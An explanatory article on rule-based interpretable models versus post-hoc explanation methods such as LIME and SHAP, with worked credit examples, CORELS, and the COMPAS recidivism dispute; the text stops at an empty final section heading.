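# Rule-based models and post-hoc explanations in machine learning

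## Rule models, opaque models and two ways to get an explanation

A machine learning model is a computer program that predicts an outcome from facts about a case, using settings learned from past cases whose outcomes are known. A bank might use one to predict whether a loan applicant will repay. Some models consist of explicit if-then rules that people can read. Others, such as large neural networks, combine so many numbers that nobody can follow the calculation. This leaves two ways to explain a prediction. A person can read the model itself, if it is simple enough, or run a separate method after training to describe what an unreadable model does. Researchers have argued for years over which is better, and part of the appeal of rules is that they seem to leave less to the judgement of the person explaining them.

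ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (2025), a specification from two international standards bodies, notes "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field. It uses "explainability" for the property that lets "a given human audience" comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. By that definition, whether a system is explainable depends partly on the audience.

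### Rules, rule lists and trees

A rule has the form "IF these conditions hold, THEN predict this outcome". Each condition is a simple test, such as "income below 20,000", and the rule applies only when all its conditions hold. Suppose a bank predicts default from three facts about an applicant: income, savings, and whether the applicant missed a payment in the past year. It could write its model as a rule set, which has no order:

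- IF missed a payment THEN default
- IF income below 20,000 AND savings below 5,000 THEN default
- (if no rule applies, predict repayment)

It could also write a rule list, where the first rule that applies settles the matter:

1. IF missed a payment THEN default
2. ELSE IF income 20,000 or more THEN repay
3. ELSE IF savings 5,000 or more THEN repay
4. ELSE default

Or it could draw a decision tree, which arranges the tests as branching questions:

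- Missed a payment?
  - Yes: default
  - No: is income below 20,000?
    - No: repay
    - Yes: are savings below 5,000?
      - Yes: default
      - No: repay

All of these give the same prediction for every applicant. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) use credit rules of this kind in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* and point out that anyone can rewrite a tree or a list as an unordered set of rules. In a tree, each path from the top question to a prediction is a rule.

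The forms do have to be read differently. Line 2 of the list treats somebody earning 20,000 as a safe borrower only if they have not missed a payment, so it has to be read together with the line before it. In a tree, exactly one path fits each applicant, whereas several rules in a set can fit at once. This is harmless while they all predict default, but if we add "IF income above 60,000 THEN repay", an applicant who earns 70,000 and missed a payment fits two rules with opposite predictions. The way to resolve such conflicts has to be decided in advance, and *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues, 2025) therefore includes a voting scheme in its definition of a rule model.

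Two numbers usually accompany a rule. Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation*, define them from counts. Let *a* be the number of cases that meet the conditions and have the predicted outcome, *b* the number that meet the conditions but have some other outcome, and *N* the number of all cases. Say the bank has records of 1,000 past loans. A hundred went to people with low income and low savings, and 80 of those borrowers defaulted. Then:

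- confidence = *a* / (*a* + *b*) = 80 / 100 = 80%
- support = *a* / *N* = 80 / 1,000 = 8%

The rule's coverage is the number of borrowers who meet its conditions, *a* + *b*, which is 100 here. A narrower rule might cover ten borrowers, of whom nine defaulted. Its confidence is higher, at 90%, but its support is only 0.9%, and if one of the nine had not defaulted, its confidence would have been 80%. Zhong and colleagues, however, use "support" for the number of cases a rule captures whatever their outcome, which Kliegr and colleagues would call coverage.

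### How a program learns rules

Programs can learn such rules from data. Cohen (1995), in *Fast Effective Rule Induction*, described one called RIPPER, and Weka, a free machine learning package, includes a version called JRip. RIPPER is an old method, but *An Empirical Comparison of Interpretable Models to Post-Hoc Explanations* (2023) still described it as very hard to beat.

RIPPER starts with the rarest outcome, here default, and keeps the most common as the fallback prediction. It splits the past loans at random, using two thirds to grow a rule and one third to prune it. To grow a rule, the program begins with no conditions, so the rule covers everybody. It tries each available condition and adds the one that best raises the share of defaulters among the people covered while still covering many defaulters. It repeats this until the rule covers nobody in the growing set who repaid.

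A rule grown this far tends to fit accidents of those particular loans. So the program cuts conditions off the end and tests the shortened versions on the other third of the data. It scores each by (*p* − *n*) / (*p* + *n*), where *p* counts the defaulters the rule covers and *n* the repayers. Suppose growing produced "income below 20,000 AND savings below 5,000 AND age below 23", with these results on the pruning loans:

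| Version of the rule | Defaulters (*p*) | Repayers (*n*) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, savings and age | 6 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Income and savings | 24 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Income only | 40 | 40 | 0 |

The program drops the age condition and keeps the other two. The score equals twice the rule's confidence minus one, so pruning picks the version of the rule with the highest confidence on loans not used to grow it.

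Next the program deletes every loan that the finished rule covers, defaulters and repayers alike, and starts again on the rest. It stops when no defaulters are left, or when the rules and their exceptions together take up over 64 bits more than the most compact version so far. A final pass returns to each rule, grows two alternatives, and keeps whichever of the three makes the rules and exceptions most compact overall. Because of the deletions, the counts for a late rule come only from leftover loans, so the confidence calculated from them may be quite different from the rule's confidence over all 1,000 loans.

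### Opaque models and explanations after training

An opaque model, or black box, is one whose computation a person cannot follow by inspecting it. Neural networks are the standard example. A random forest is also opaque, because a patient reader could follow any one of its decision trees but not the combined vote of hundreds. Opacity is different from secrecy. Zhong and colleagues consider lenders who keep a readable rule model confidential and give each refused applicant a reason that is true of the model but reveals as little else about it as possible.

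A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. It may be an attribution, which gives each input variable a number for its share in a prediction, or a surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate the opaque one. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 papers on how to evaluate explanations, also lists explanations by example (for instance, the smallest change to an application that would have reversed the decision), explanations by higher-level concepts, and explanations in ordinary language.

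A global explanation describes how a model behaves across all cases, while a local one covers a single case or its near neighbours. In a rule model, the rule that applied to an applicant is the local explanation and the full list of rules is the global one. A local explanation from a post-hoc method can mislead when someone reads it as general policy. Zhong and colleagues took rules from LIME, a method that fits a simple model around one case, and used them to predict a rule model's decisions on other applicants. The false positive rates were 19.8%, 15.7% and 3.3% on three credit datasets, compared with zero for explanations drawn from the model's own rules. This is a harsh test of a local method, and they admit that they coerced LIME into the comparison.

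### Rules as the model and rules about a model

Much of the confusion in this debate arises because rules are both a kind of model and a way to explain other models. Kliegr and colleagues note that people widely use rules to communicate what other kinds of model do. These rules can match the original model exactly, as when someone writes out a decision tree path by path, but they normally only approximate a neural network or a decision forest.

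*An Empirical Comparison* covers both uses of rules, as a model and as an explanation of another model. It trained random forests on several datasets, including census records (to predict whether a person earns over 50,000 a year) and German credit records (to predict whether an applicant is a good or bad risk). A method called GLocalX then produced rules to explain each forest by merging many local rule explanations into a global set. JRip learned rules directly from the data, without access to the forest. The two outputs look alike. But if a bank adopts JRip's rules as its model, the rule that fits an applicant is the reason for the decision, and a bad rule leads to a bad decision. If the bank runs the forest and publishes GLocalX's rules, the forest makes the decision and the published rule may disagree with it. Judging a claim about how trustworthy "rules" are therefore requires knowing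 which program made the decision.

### Fidelity and faithfulness

Fidelity is how often an explanation gives the same output as the model it explains. Faithfulness also requires the explanation to reflect the computation that the model actually performs, so an explanation can match the model's output every time and still be unfaithful.

Suppose a bank gives a "basic" account to every customer with an income below 20,000 and to nobody else. Its neural network uses only income and predicts default when income is below 20,000. An analyst fits a surrogate and gets the rule "IF the account is basic THEN default". The rule agrees with the network on every customer, so its fidelity is 100%, but it is a false description of what the network computes. If the bank moves a low earner to a standard account, the rule predicts repayment while the network still predicts default. A refused applicant who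 changed accounts because of the explanation would be refused again.

The census results in *An Empirical Comparison* are a real example of something close to this. JRip's rules matched the forest's predictions more often than GLocalX's rules did, and the two sets of rules were very different. Only GLocalX had access to the forest, so JRip's rules probably matched the forest's predictions because JRip and the forest had learned from the same data.

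Not everyone distinguishes fidelity from faithfulness. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) treats "faithfulness" as another name for fidelity, while Dembinsky and colleagues use "fidelity" for the stricter idea. In the literature on surrogates, they found 34 references for tests of whether a surrogate's outputs match the model's, but only three for tests of whether its internal workings do, so a report of high fidelity is most likely based on a test of outputs.

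It is still worth checking how well a simpler model's outputs match those of the model it explains. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) explained a neural network that grades student essays by fitting a random forest to its scores. The forest accounted for 81% to 95% of the variation in those scores on held-out essays, and the study required a close match before interpreting anything. Because a forest is itself hard to read, the study then used feature attributions to explain the forest, and these describe the essay grader only to the extent that the forest matches its scores.

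Fidelity also doesn't measure accuracy on real outcomes, so a surrogate can imitate a model closely and still miss what made the model useful. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted surrogates to neural networks that predict quantities, and found several that matched the network closely but predicted the real outcomes worse than plain linear models trained directly on the data.

### Where judgement enters, and what "bias" means

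An explanation is subjective to the extent that it depends on choices or interpretations about which competent people could differ. Such differences can arise when someone builds a model or an explanation, chooses among several candidates, or reads the result.

Building a rule model requires human judgement. Someone has to choose the variables, the stopping point and the pruning formula. For RIPPER, Cohen replaced an earlier pruning formula because it scored a rule with 2,000 correct cases and 1,000 errors higher than a rule with 1,000 correct cases and one error. Few people would object to the change, but it was a judgement about what makes a good rule, and it affects every rule that RIPPER learns. JRip adds more settings, including the share of data used for pruning, the number of final passes and the seed for the random split. Anyone who builds a post-hoc explanation has to choose comparable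 settings.

The data often do not determine a single model or explanation, so people have to choose. Many different models may predict about equally well (together they are called the Rashomon set), and Dembinsky and colleagues cite evidence that different methods can give conflicting explanations of the same prediction by the same model.

Dembinsky and colleagues separate the production of an explanation from its interpretation, the step at which a person gives it meaning. They describe a heatmap that marks an unexpected part of an image as decisive. The model may have relied on the wrong thing, or the explanation method may have failed, and the viewer cannot tell which by studying the heatmap. A rule that is itself the model removes that doubt, because no separate method is needed to explain the decision. The reader must still work out what the rule means, for instance whether low income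 causes default or only accompanies something else that does.

"Bias" also has several meanings. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) distinguish systemic, statistical and human bias in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, written for the US standards agency NIST. Systemic bias is unfairness in institutions that ends up in the data. If a bank's staff once pursued late payers harder in some districts than in others, rules learned from its records can visibly repeat that pattern. Statistical bias is error that is consistently in one direction. Cohen found an example in RIPPER's predecessor, which tended to stop too soon when a problem called for many small rules, and so left rules out. (Textbooks also use "bias" neutrally, as when Fürnkranz et al. (2012), in *Rule Learning in a Nutshell*, call the limits on what form rules may take the "language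 bias" of a learning problem.) Human bias includes cognitive bias, a systematic error in a person's reasoning. A loan officer who trusts the 90% rule over the 80% rule, without noticing that it rests on ten borrowers, makes this kind of error even if the data are fair and the program ran correctly.

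## The case for using rules instead of opaque models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that for high-stakes decisions, organisations should build models that people can read instead of training opaque models and then trying to explain them. Her argument covers decisions such as bail, parole, loans and medical treatment, along with any model that its users need to troubleshoot. Her leading examples of readable models are rule lists and decision trees. She also includes scoring sheets on which a doctor adds up a few points, and an image classifier that compares parts of a bird with parts of birds in its training photographs.

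Cynthia Rudin uses "black box" both for models that are too complicated to follow and for models that their owners keep secret. Her main example, a criminal risk score called COMPAS, may well be simple but secret. If so, it provides only limited evidence about complicated models.

### Why an explanation may not be enough

An explanation that matched the opaque model in every case could replace it. Rudin therefore reasons that if an organisation still needs the model, the explanation must be wrong in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and someone who receives one can't tell whether theirs is wrong.

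An explanation may use different variables from the model even when their outputs agree. Her example is models that predict whether somebody will be arrested again, most of which use age and criminal history but not race. Race is correlated with both in the data she has worked with, so a surrogate could match the model fairly well using a rule that predicts arrest because the person is black. A judge who read that rule would believe something false about the model, which cannot happen when the model itself is a set of rules.

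The first step of the argument holds only for an explanation that matches the model's output on every possible input. A simple explanation can match a complex model exactly on every case so far and then fail on the next, like the rule about basic bank accounts in the previous section. Such a match doesn't make the model redundant, because nobody knows whether it will last.

An explanation can also be exactly true without reproducing the whole model. "This model never uses your postcode" may be correct and useful while leaving out nearly everything else. In Rudin's related example, a lender's rule set might contain hundreds of rules for refusing a loan, but a refused applicant needs to see only one that applies, because that rule alone is a sufficient reason for the refusal. A lender can give exact partial explanations of an opaque model too. It can rerun the model with $1,000 less debt and,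 if the model approves the loan, truthfully tell the applicant that they would have qualified. Rudin objects to such statements partly because they may not help. Several changes might reverse a decision, and the lender doesn't know whether this applicant would find it easier to pay off debt or to get a better-paid job.

The point about the 90% explanation is also too broad. Anyone with access to both the model and the surrogate can run them on a particular case and see whether they agree. Applicants and defendants usually can't do this, so they depend on the organisation to check. But the check shows only whether the two outputs match. The surrogate may still have used different variables from the model, and that risk is the most serious part of her argument.

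None of this would justify giving up an opaque model that predicted much better. Rudin believed the difference in accuracy was often negligible for tabular data whose columns each have a clear meaning, and she had not yet found a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box. Rudin and Carlson (2019) went further in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, claiming that one can "pretty much always" find an accurate interpretable model, even in place of a deep neural network. Rudin still held her main position in August 2026, when she told Scallan in *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026) that noisy data often cannot support a more complex model and that many datasets allow many equally good models, some of them simple.

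### How CORELS finds a rule list

Even if a good short rule list exists, somebody has to find it. RIPPER builds its rules one condition at a time, so it can miss a better combination, and its user can't tell how much better the best list would have been. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, presented a program that finds the best list and proves that it is the best. Rudin is one of the authors. The program is called CORELS, short for Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists, and it gives every list a score, where lower is better:

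score = share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The fallback prediction at the end doesn't count as a rule. The user chooses λ (lambda), the penalty for each rule. At λ = 0.005, an extra rule must lower the error rate by at least half a percentage point to be worth including. In the recidivism data described below, that means about 31 fewer errors among the 6,217 people in each training set.

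The user also supplies candidate conditions, such as "male and aged 18 to 20". CORELS builds lists from the top down, adding one condition at a time and giving each the prediction that is right for most of the people it applies to. Trying every list would take far too long, so the program tries to reject lists early, based on their first few rules. Later rules can't undo a mistake made by an earlier one, so the mistakes so far, plus the penalty for the rules so far, set a minimum score for every list that starts the same way.

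Suppose the best complete list found so far scores 0.350, and the program is considering a two-rule opening that already misclassifies 34.5% of all the people in the data. The lowest score any list with that opening could reach is:

0.345 + (2 × 0.005) = 0.355

This is worse than 0.350, so CORELS discards the opening and every longer list that begins with it.

Other shortcuts shrink the search further. When several openings contain the same rules in different orders, CORELS keeps only the best order. It also looks for people whose recorded facts are identical but whose outcomes differ. Any model must get some of them wrong, so CORELS adds those unavoidable errors to the minimum score. This last shortcut made the biggest difference on the recidivism data. Without it, the program ran out of memory after more than two hours. With all the shortcuts, it took about a minute on average. It usually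 found the best list within a second or so and spent most of the run proving that no better list existed. It examined about 28 million openings, compared with 25 billion for a search of every opening of up to five rules. The program can explore openings in several orders, and *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) notes that the order affects the speed but not the final score, given enough time and memory.

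The certificate guarantees that no other list built from the same menu has a lower score on the same training data at the same λ. It doesn't guarantee accuracy on new people or cover the choices made in building the menu. For the recidivism data, Angelino's team replaced three broad age groups with narrower ones for young people, and different age bands could have led to a different "optimal" list. The certificate also doesn't show that the list is the only good one. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) extends CORELS to find all the lists that score nearly as well.

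CORELS may also fail to certify that its list is optimal. Angelino and colleagues warn that it could struggle to prove optimality when the data has many relevant, highly correlated variables, and *Fairwashing* (2019) notes that on data with many variables it can stop early and return a list that is not the best.

### A three-rule list and the COMPAS score

COMPAS is a commercial score, from 1 to 10, that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to judge how likely somebody is to reoffend. Its owner, Northpointe, now trades as equivant. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and matched them to later criminal records. From these data CORELS produced a list that, in paraphrase, runs:

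1. IF the person is male and aged 18 to 20 THEN predict a new arrest within two years
2. ELSE IF the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences THEN predict arrest
3. ELSE IF the person has more than three prior offences THEN predict arrest
4. ELSE predict no arrest

In a 2017 paper, Angelino and colleagues split the 6,907 usable records into ten parts. They trained CORELS ten times, each time on nine parts, and tested it on the remaining part. Its rule lists were correct 66.5% of the time on average. COMPAS was correct 66.0% of the time on the same people, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. The gap is much smaller than the variation between the ten tests, so neither is better. Neither is very good, since about 46% of the people reoffended and predicting "no arrest" for everybody would be correct 54% of the time. A shorter list that used only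 age and prior offences also did about as well as COMPAS.

The figure for COMPAS fits ProPublica's own. The counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, from 2016, work out at about 65% correct overall. (ProPublica's better-known figure of 61% is the share of people with medium or high scores who went on to reoffend.)

The data have problems, however. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) identifies an important mistake in how ProPublica processed its two-year files, which CORELS also used. The mistake could change the accuracy of both models, but it is less likely to favour one over the other because both were tested against the same records. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues) objects more generally to using these data as a benchmark without regard to how criminal justice works. The result does show that a secret score had no visible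 advantage over three rules in the county that supplied the data, but not that a court should adopt the rules. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) does not recommend using such a list.

The rules did not remove the racial disparity that made COMPAS notorious. ProPublica found that among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS wrongly rated 45% of black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Angelino and colleagues found that their lists also had a much higher false positive rate for black defendants, although the lists do not use race. They suggest this is because black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had more recorded crimes, 4.4 on average compared with 2.6. Anybody can see from the list that its predictions depend on age and prior offences, but people who read the same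 list can still disagree about whether it is fair to use them.

### Inferring a hidden model from outside

Nobody outside the company could read COMPAS in this way, so people tried to work out from its scores whether it used race. ProPublica fitted a regression, a formula that estimates how much each variable contributes, to the scores of 6,172 defendants. It reported that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score, after adjusting for prior crimes, later reoffending, age and sex. In its main story, ProPublica wrote that the test had "isolated the effect of race".

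The company rejected the charge of bias, and equivant's *Continuing the Conversation On Bias* states that the assessment data do not include race. However, the COMPAS questionnaire includes questions such as how hard the person finds it to get a job above the minimum wage, and the answers could serve as a proxy for race.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to reconstruct part of the COMPAS score. They tested a formula from the COMPAS practitioner's guide, in which the score falls by the same amount with each year of age, by plotting defendants' raw scores against their ages. Somebody with no criminal history before a first arrest at their current age should have the lowest possible score for that age, so the bottom edge of the plot should show the effect of age alone. If the guide were right, that edge would be straight, but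 it was bent. The general score fell by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, 0.032 a year from then to 50, and 0.021 a year after that.

They then subtracted this age effect and tried to predict the rest of the score, with and without race. Including race made little difference, as the typical error of their most accurate model was 0.506 with it and 0.520 without it. They hypothesize that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

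Their reconstruction also assumes that each input adds to the score separately, and they had no answers to the 22 questions on work, education and drug use. Their models left much of the score unexplained. They criticise ProPublica for assuming a straight-line effect of age, but ProPublica's published regression table puts age into bands (under 25, over 45 and those in between). With bands that wide, the regression could still attribute some of the effect of age to race. Their other criticism is stronger. They could predict the scores almost as well without race, so a formula that uses race and predicts the scores well does not prove that COMPAS uses race.

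Northpointe later replied that the formula in its guide was an informal description and that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin and colleagues took this to mean that they had probably been right about age. They had to infer from scores what the company could have told them in one sentence. Competent people also reached opposite conclusions about race from largely the same public records, whereas they could have checked the role of race in the CORELS list by reading it.

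According to the same exchange, Northpointe describes COMPAS as a logistic regression with a few transformed variables, which experts could understand if the company published it. The dispute is therefore better evidence against secrecy than against complexity. It is still relevant to opaque models that are not secret, because surrogates for those can be unfaithful too. But researchers who have access to such a model can change one input at a time and see how the output changes, which nobody could do with COMPAS.

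Secrecy also causes practical harm. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner, was refused parole after somebody entered wrong information into his COMPAS form. According to Rudin and colleagues, he could not get the decision changed because he could not show that the error had affected his score. Rudin argues that such errors must be common, since with over 130 answers and an error rate of 1%, more than half of all questionnaires would contain a mistake. This overstates the risk to the scores, which use only some of the answers. The *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant's 2018 reply to another critic, says the risk score has six inputs, and Rudin and colleagues accept that the violence score depends on at most 26 of the 137 questionnaire variables. At the same error rate, a score based on 26 answers would still involve a mistake about 23% of the time, which is a high rate when the score can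 keep a person in prison.

### The New York power grid

Rudin traces her views to a project with Con Edison, which runs New York City's electricity grid, to predict where the grid would fail. The data included repair notes that were hard to understand and cable records from the nineteenth century. She told Scallan that she first used a black box method, which recommended repairs that made no sense. She then switched to very simple models and showed them to the company's engineers. Because the engineers could read the models, they could point out problems in both the models and the data, and the accuracy improved until it was much better than the black box's.

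Rudin reports that the methods differed by at most 1% in performance when the data stayed fixed, and that the large gains came from correcting the data and trying again. On this view, a comparison on a fixed dataset misses much of the value of a readable model, because it leaves out the gains from fixing mistakes that people would have found by reading the model.

The evidence is Rudin's recollection of one project, and she doesn't say how well an opaque model would have done on the corrected data. If the methods were within 1% of each other on any fixed dataset, the opaque model might have done just as well. The engineers would still have needed some way to find the errors, but a post-hoc explanation can sometimes reveal them. Rudin describes a neural network for reading chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of machine, not the patient's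 condition. She writes that an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have exposed the problem.

### A duty to use the readable model

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. Sellers of black boxes would have to show that no such model existed, and could be liable for something like false advertising if one did. Her weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurately interpretable methods perform on the same task. Buyers could then decide whether any extra accuracy justified giving up an interpretable model.

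Under the stronger version, a regulator would have to decide what counts as the same performance. COMPAS and the three-rule list are an easy case, but a black box might be one point more accurate overall and worse for some group. The regulator would also have to decide how hard a company must search before it can say that no readable model is good enough. CORELS could help, since it can certify that no short rule list built from a given set of conditions scores better than the one it found, but a different set of conditions or another kind of readable model might still succeed. The weaker version needs no threshold, though a company could still make the readable model look bad by putting little effort into it.

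Rudin sees the main obstacle as commercial. A company that charges for each prediction would struggle to sell three rules that a judge could memorise, so it has a reason to keep its model secret or complicated. The company also doesn't bear the harm when a wrong score lengthens someone's prison sentence. She suggests paying developers a lump sum and then releasing the model to the public, and expects academics and charitable foundations to take on some of the work. She concedes that too broad a mandate could drive companies away from problems where machine learning would help. A patent might also protect a model without hiding it, and by 2020, according to Rudin and colleagues, Northpointe was trying to make COMPAS public under one.

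## The case for keeping opaque models and explaining them

Rudin's proposed ban leaves open what to do when no readable model performs as well as the opaque one. Babic and Cohen (2023) call post-hoc explanation "fool's gold" in *Algorithmic Explainability*, but accept that an interpretable model may be less accurate in medicine and other fields. In a comparison on nearly 100 datasets, reported in the business school magazine INSEAD Knowledge, a readable model lost no accuracy on almost 70%. On the rest, replacing the opaque model would presumably lead to more wrong predictions. If a hospital replaced a model that misses 5 tumours in 100 with a readable one that misses 8, three more of every hundred patients with cancer would go undiagnosed.

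Some philosophers conclude that accuracy matters more than explanation. Doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody understands, provided trials show that they work, and on this view diagnostic models should be judged the same way. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, replies that evidence that a model is accurate carries over to new settings less well than evidence that a drug works. A model that was accurate at one hospital can fail at another that labels its records differently or uses another kind of camera. So even people who put accuracy first have a reason to find out what a model relies on. Grote would do this by building readable parts into the model, but doubts that very simple models are feasible in clinical medicine.

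Post-hoc methods explain a model without changing it. The three described below only require running the model on selected inputs, so they work on almost any model, and a developer can use the same method to compare several candidates. The explanations can also use simpler terms than the model does. For example, an explanation of a text classifier can refer to whole words even though the classifier may turn each word into a long list of numbers. Post-hoc explanations can also answer a narrow question, such as a refused applicant's question about one decision.

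### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. To explain how a model classified a piece of text, LIME takes these steps:

1. Make thousands of variants of the text by deleting words at random.
2. Run the opaque model on each variant and record its output.
3. Give each variant a weight, which is larger the closer the variant is to the original.
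4. Fit a simple formula to the outputs, using no more than a set number of words.

The weight is exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is the distance from the original and σ, which the user chooses, sets how quickly the weight falls. The formula adds up one number for each word present. LIME picks the numbers that minimize the weighted sum of squared errors and presents them as the explanation.

Suppose a model estimates the probability that a message comes from a discussion group about atheism, and a message contains two words of interest:

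| Words kept | Model's output |
|---|---|
| "Posting" and "God" | 0.9 |
| "Posting" only | 0.8 |
| "God" only | 0.3 |
| Neither | 0.2 |

In the formula 0.2 + 0.6 × (Posting) + 0.1 × (God), each bracket is 1 if the word is present and 0 if not. The formula fits all four rows. Its weights show that "Posting" contributes six times as much as "God".

Real models rarely fit such a formula this neatly. If the output changes in a complicated way even close to the original case, no formula of this kind will describe it well, though LIME can measure the misfit on its own samples and report it. The choice of terms also limits what an explanation can express. For images, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words, and Ribeiro and colleagues point out that greying out patches could never explain a model that labels a photo "retro" because the whole picture is sepia.

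### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which borrows a formula that game theorists use to divide a team's winnings among its members. It starts from a baseline, the output expected when none of the inputs is known. It then reveals the inputs one at a time and credits each with the change in the output. Because the credit can depend on the order, SHAP averages it over every possible order. For input *i*, the result is:

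φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *M* is the number of inputs, *S* is a group of inputs that doesn't include *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the expected output when only the inputs in *S* are known. The sum runs over every such group. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*, and the second is the change in expected output when *i* also becomes known.

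Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that give each input one number and add the numbers up, only this formula has three properties:

- The baseline and the attributions add up to the model's output.
- An input that is missing from the case gets zero.
- If the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution doesn't fall.

LIME's usual weights don't guarantee all three properties. Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights would make LIME's fitting step produce the SHAP values, and called the result Kernel SHAP. It gives most weight to samples that keep nearly all the inputs or nearly none, whereas LIME's weights fall with distance from the original. Calculating the values exactly is slow because even 20 inputs form over a million groups, so in practice Kernel SHAP estimates them from a sample of those groups.

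*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that SHAP's answer is unique only once somebody has chosen *v*, and the theorem leaves that choice open. In the earlier example, the bank's network uses only income, and basic accounts belong to all customers earning below 20,000 and to no one else. Suppose these low earners are 20% of customers and the network outputs 1, for "default", only for them, so the baseline is 0.2. By Lundberg and Lee's definition, *v* is the average output for customers who share the known facts. Everyone with a basic account has a low income, so learning only that a customer has a basic account raises the expected output from 0.2 to 1. For a low earner, SHAP therefore gives income and account type 0.4 each, although the network doesn't use account type.

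Lundberg and Lee also offer a shortcut that treats the inputs as independent. It keeps the account type fixed and draws incomes at random from all customers. The account type then makes no difference and gets 0, while income gets 0.8. In this case the shortcut describes the network more faithfully.

### "A and B" or "A or B"

Attributions can also hide how inputs combine. Suppose A means low income, B means low savings, and an output of 1 means that the bank refuses the loan. Compare two models:

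| True of the applicant | Model 1: refuse if A and B | Model 2: refuse if A or B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0 | 1 |
| B only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

An applicant has low income and low savings, and the baseline applicant has neither. In the "and" model, the fact revealed second gets all the credit, because the first alone doesn't change the output. In the "or" model, the fact revealed first gets all the credit, because adding the second changes nothing. Each fact comes first in half of the orders, so SHAP gives each fact 0.5 in both models.

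Building up savings is enough to get the applicant the loan under the "and" model, but under the "or" model the bank will still refuse. Writing the models as rules makes the difference obvious. The first is "IF A AND B THEN refuse", while the second is "IF A THEN refuse" together with "IF B THEN refuse".

Post-hoc methods can produce rules too, so this doesn't show that the bank has to use a rule model. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) lists Anchors with LIME and SHAP as a leading method. Anchors looks for a rule that "anchors" one prediction, meaning that while the rule's conditions hold, the model's prediction stays the same nearly every time, even as the other inputs vary. The user sets the threshold, for example 95%. Suppose Anchors keeps A (low income) fixed and sets B to true or false with equal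 chance. The "or" model refuses every time, so "low income" is an anchor by itself. The "and" model refuses only half the time, so the anchor has to include both conditions.

An anchor can still leave out something important. Under the "or" model, "low savings" would also be an anchor, and an applicant who sees only "low income" might get a better-paid job and be refused again.

SHAP's defenders have another reply, which is to calculate interactions as well. For two inputs and this baseline, the interaction is:

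output with both − output with A only − output with B only + output with neither

This is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for the "and" model and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the "or" model. A positive value means the facts have their effect together, and a negative one means their effects overlap. According to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), Tree SHAP, a version of SHAP for tree-based models, estimates an interaction index of this kind. So the example counts against showing people one number for each input, but not against Shapley methods in general.

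Interactions between pairs can also fail to distinguish two models. Suppose one model refuses an applicant when at least two of three facts are true, and another refuses when an odd number are true. For an applicant with all three, SHAP gives each fact a value of one third in both models. The interaction for each pair, averaged over whether the third fact is present, is zero in both. A three-way interaction would distinguish the models, but an explanation that includes it is harder to read than the rules themselves.

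### Finding faults in a model

Developers can use post-hoc explanations to catch a model that gets the right answers for bad reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94% of the held-out test messages correctly. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The test score did not reveal the problem because the test messages came from the same collection and had the same pattern.

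*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) describes a study by DeGrave and colleagues of networks that detected a viral infection from chest X-rays. Heatmaps of the important regions highlighted the edges of the images and the markers that label the left and right sides of the body. The researchers checked this by swapping markers between positive and negative images, which changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, so the networks could use the markers to tell them apart. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.

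These cases answer part of Rudin's objection, since a method that is only approximately right about a model can still expose a serious fault, which developers can then confirm by experiment. But recognising the fault took knowledge of radiology and of where the images came from, because the heatmaps highlighted the markers just as they highlighted cloudy patches in the lungs, though only the patches were a sign of disease.

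### Explaining the model and explaining the world

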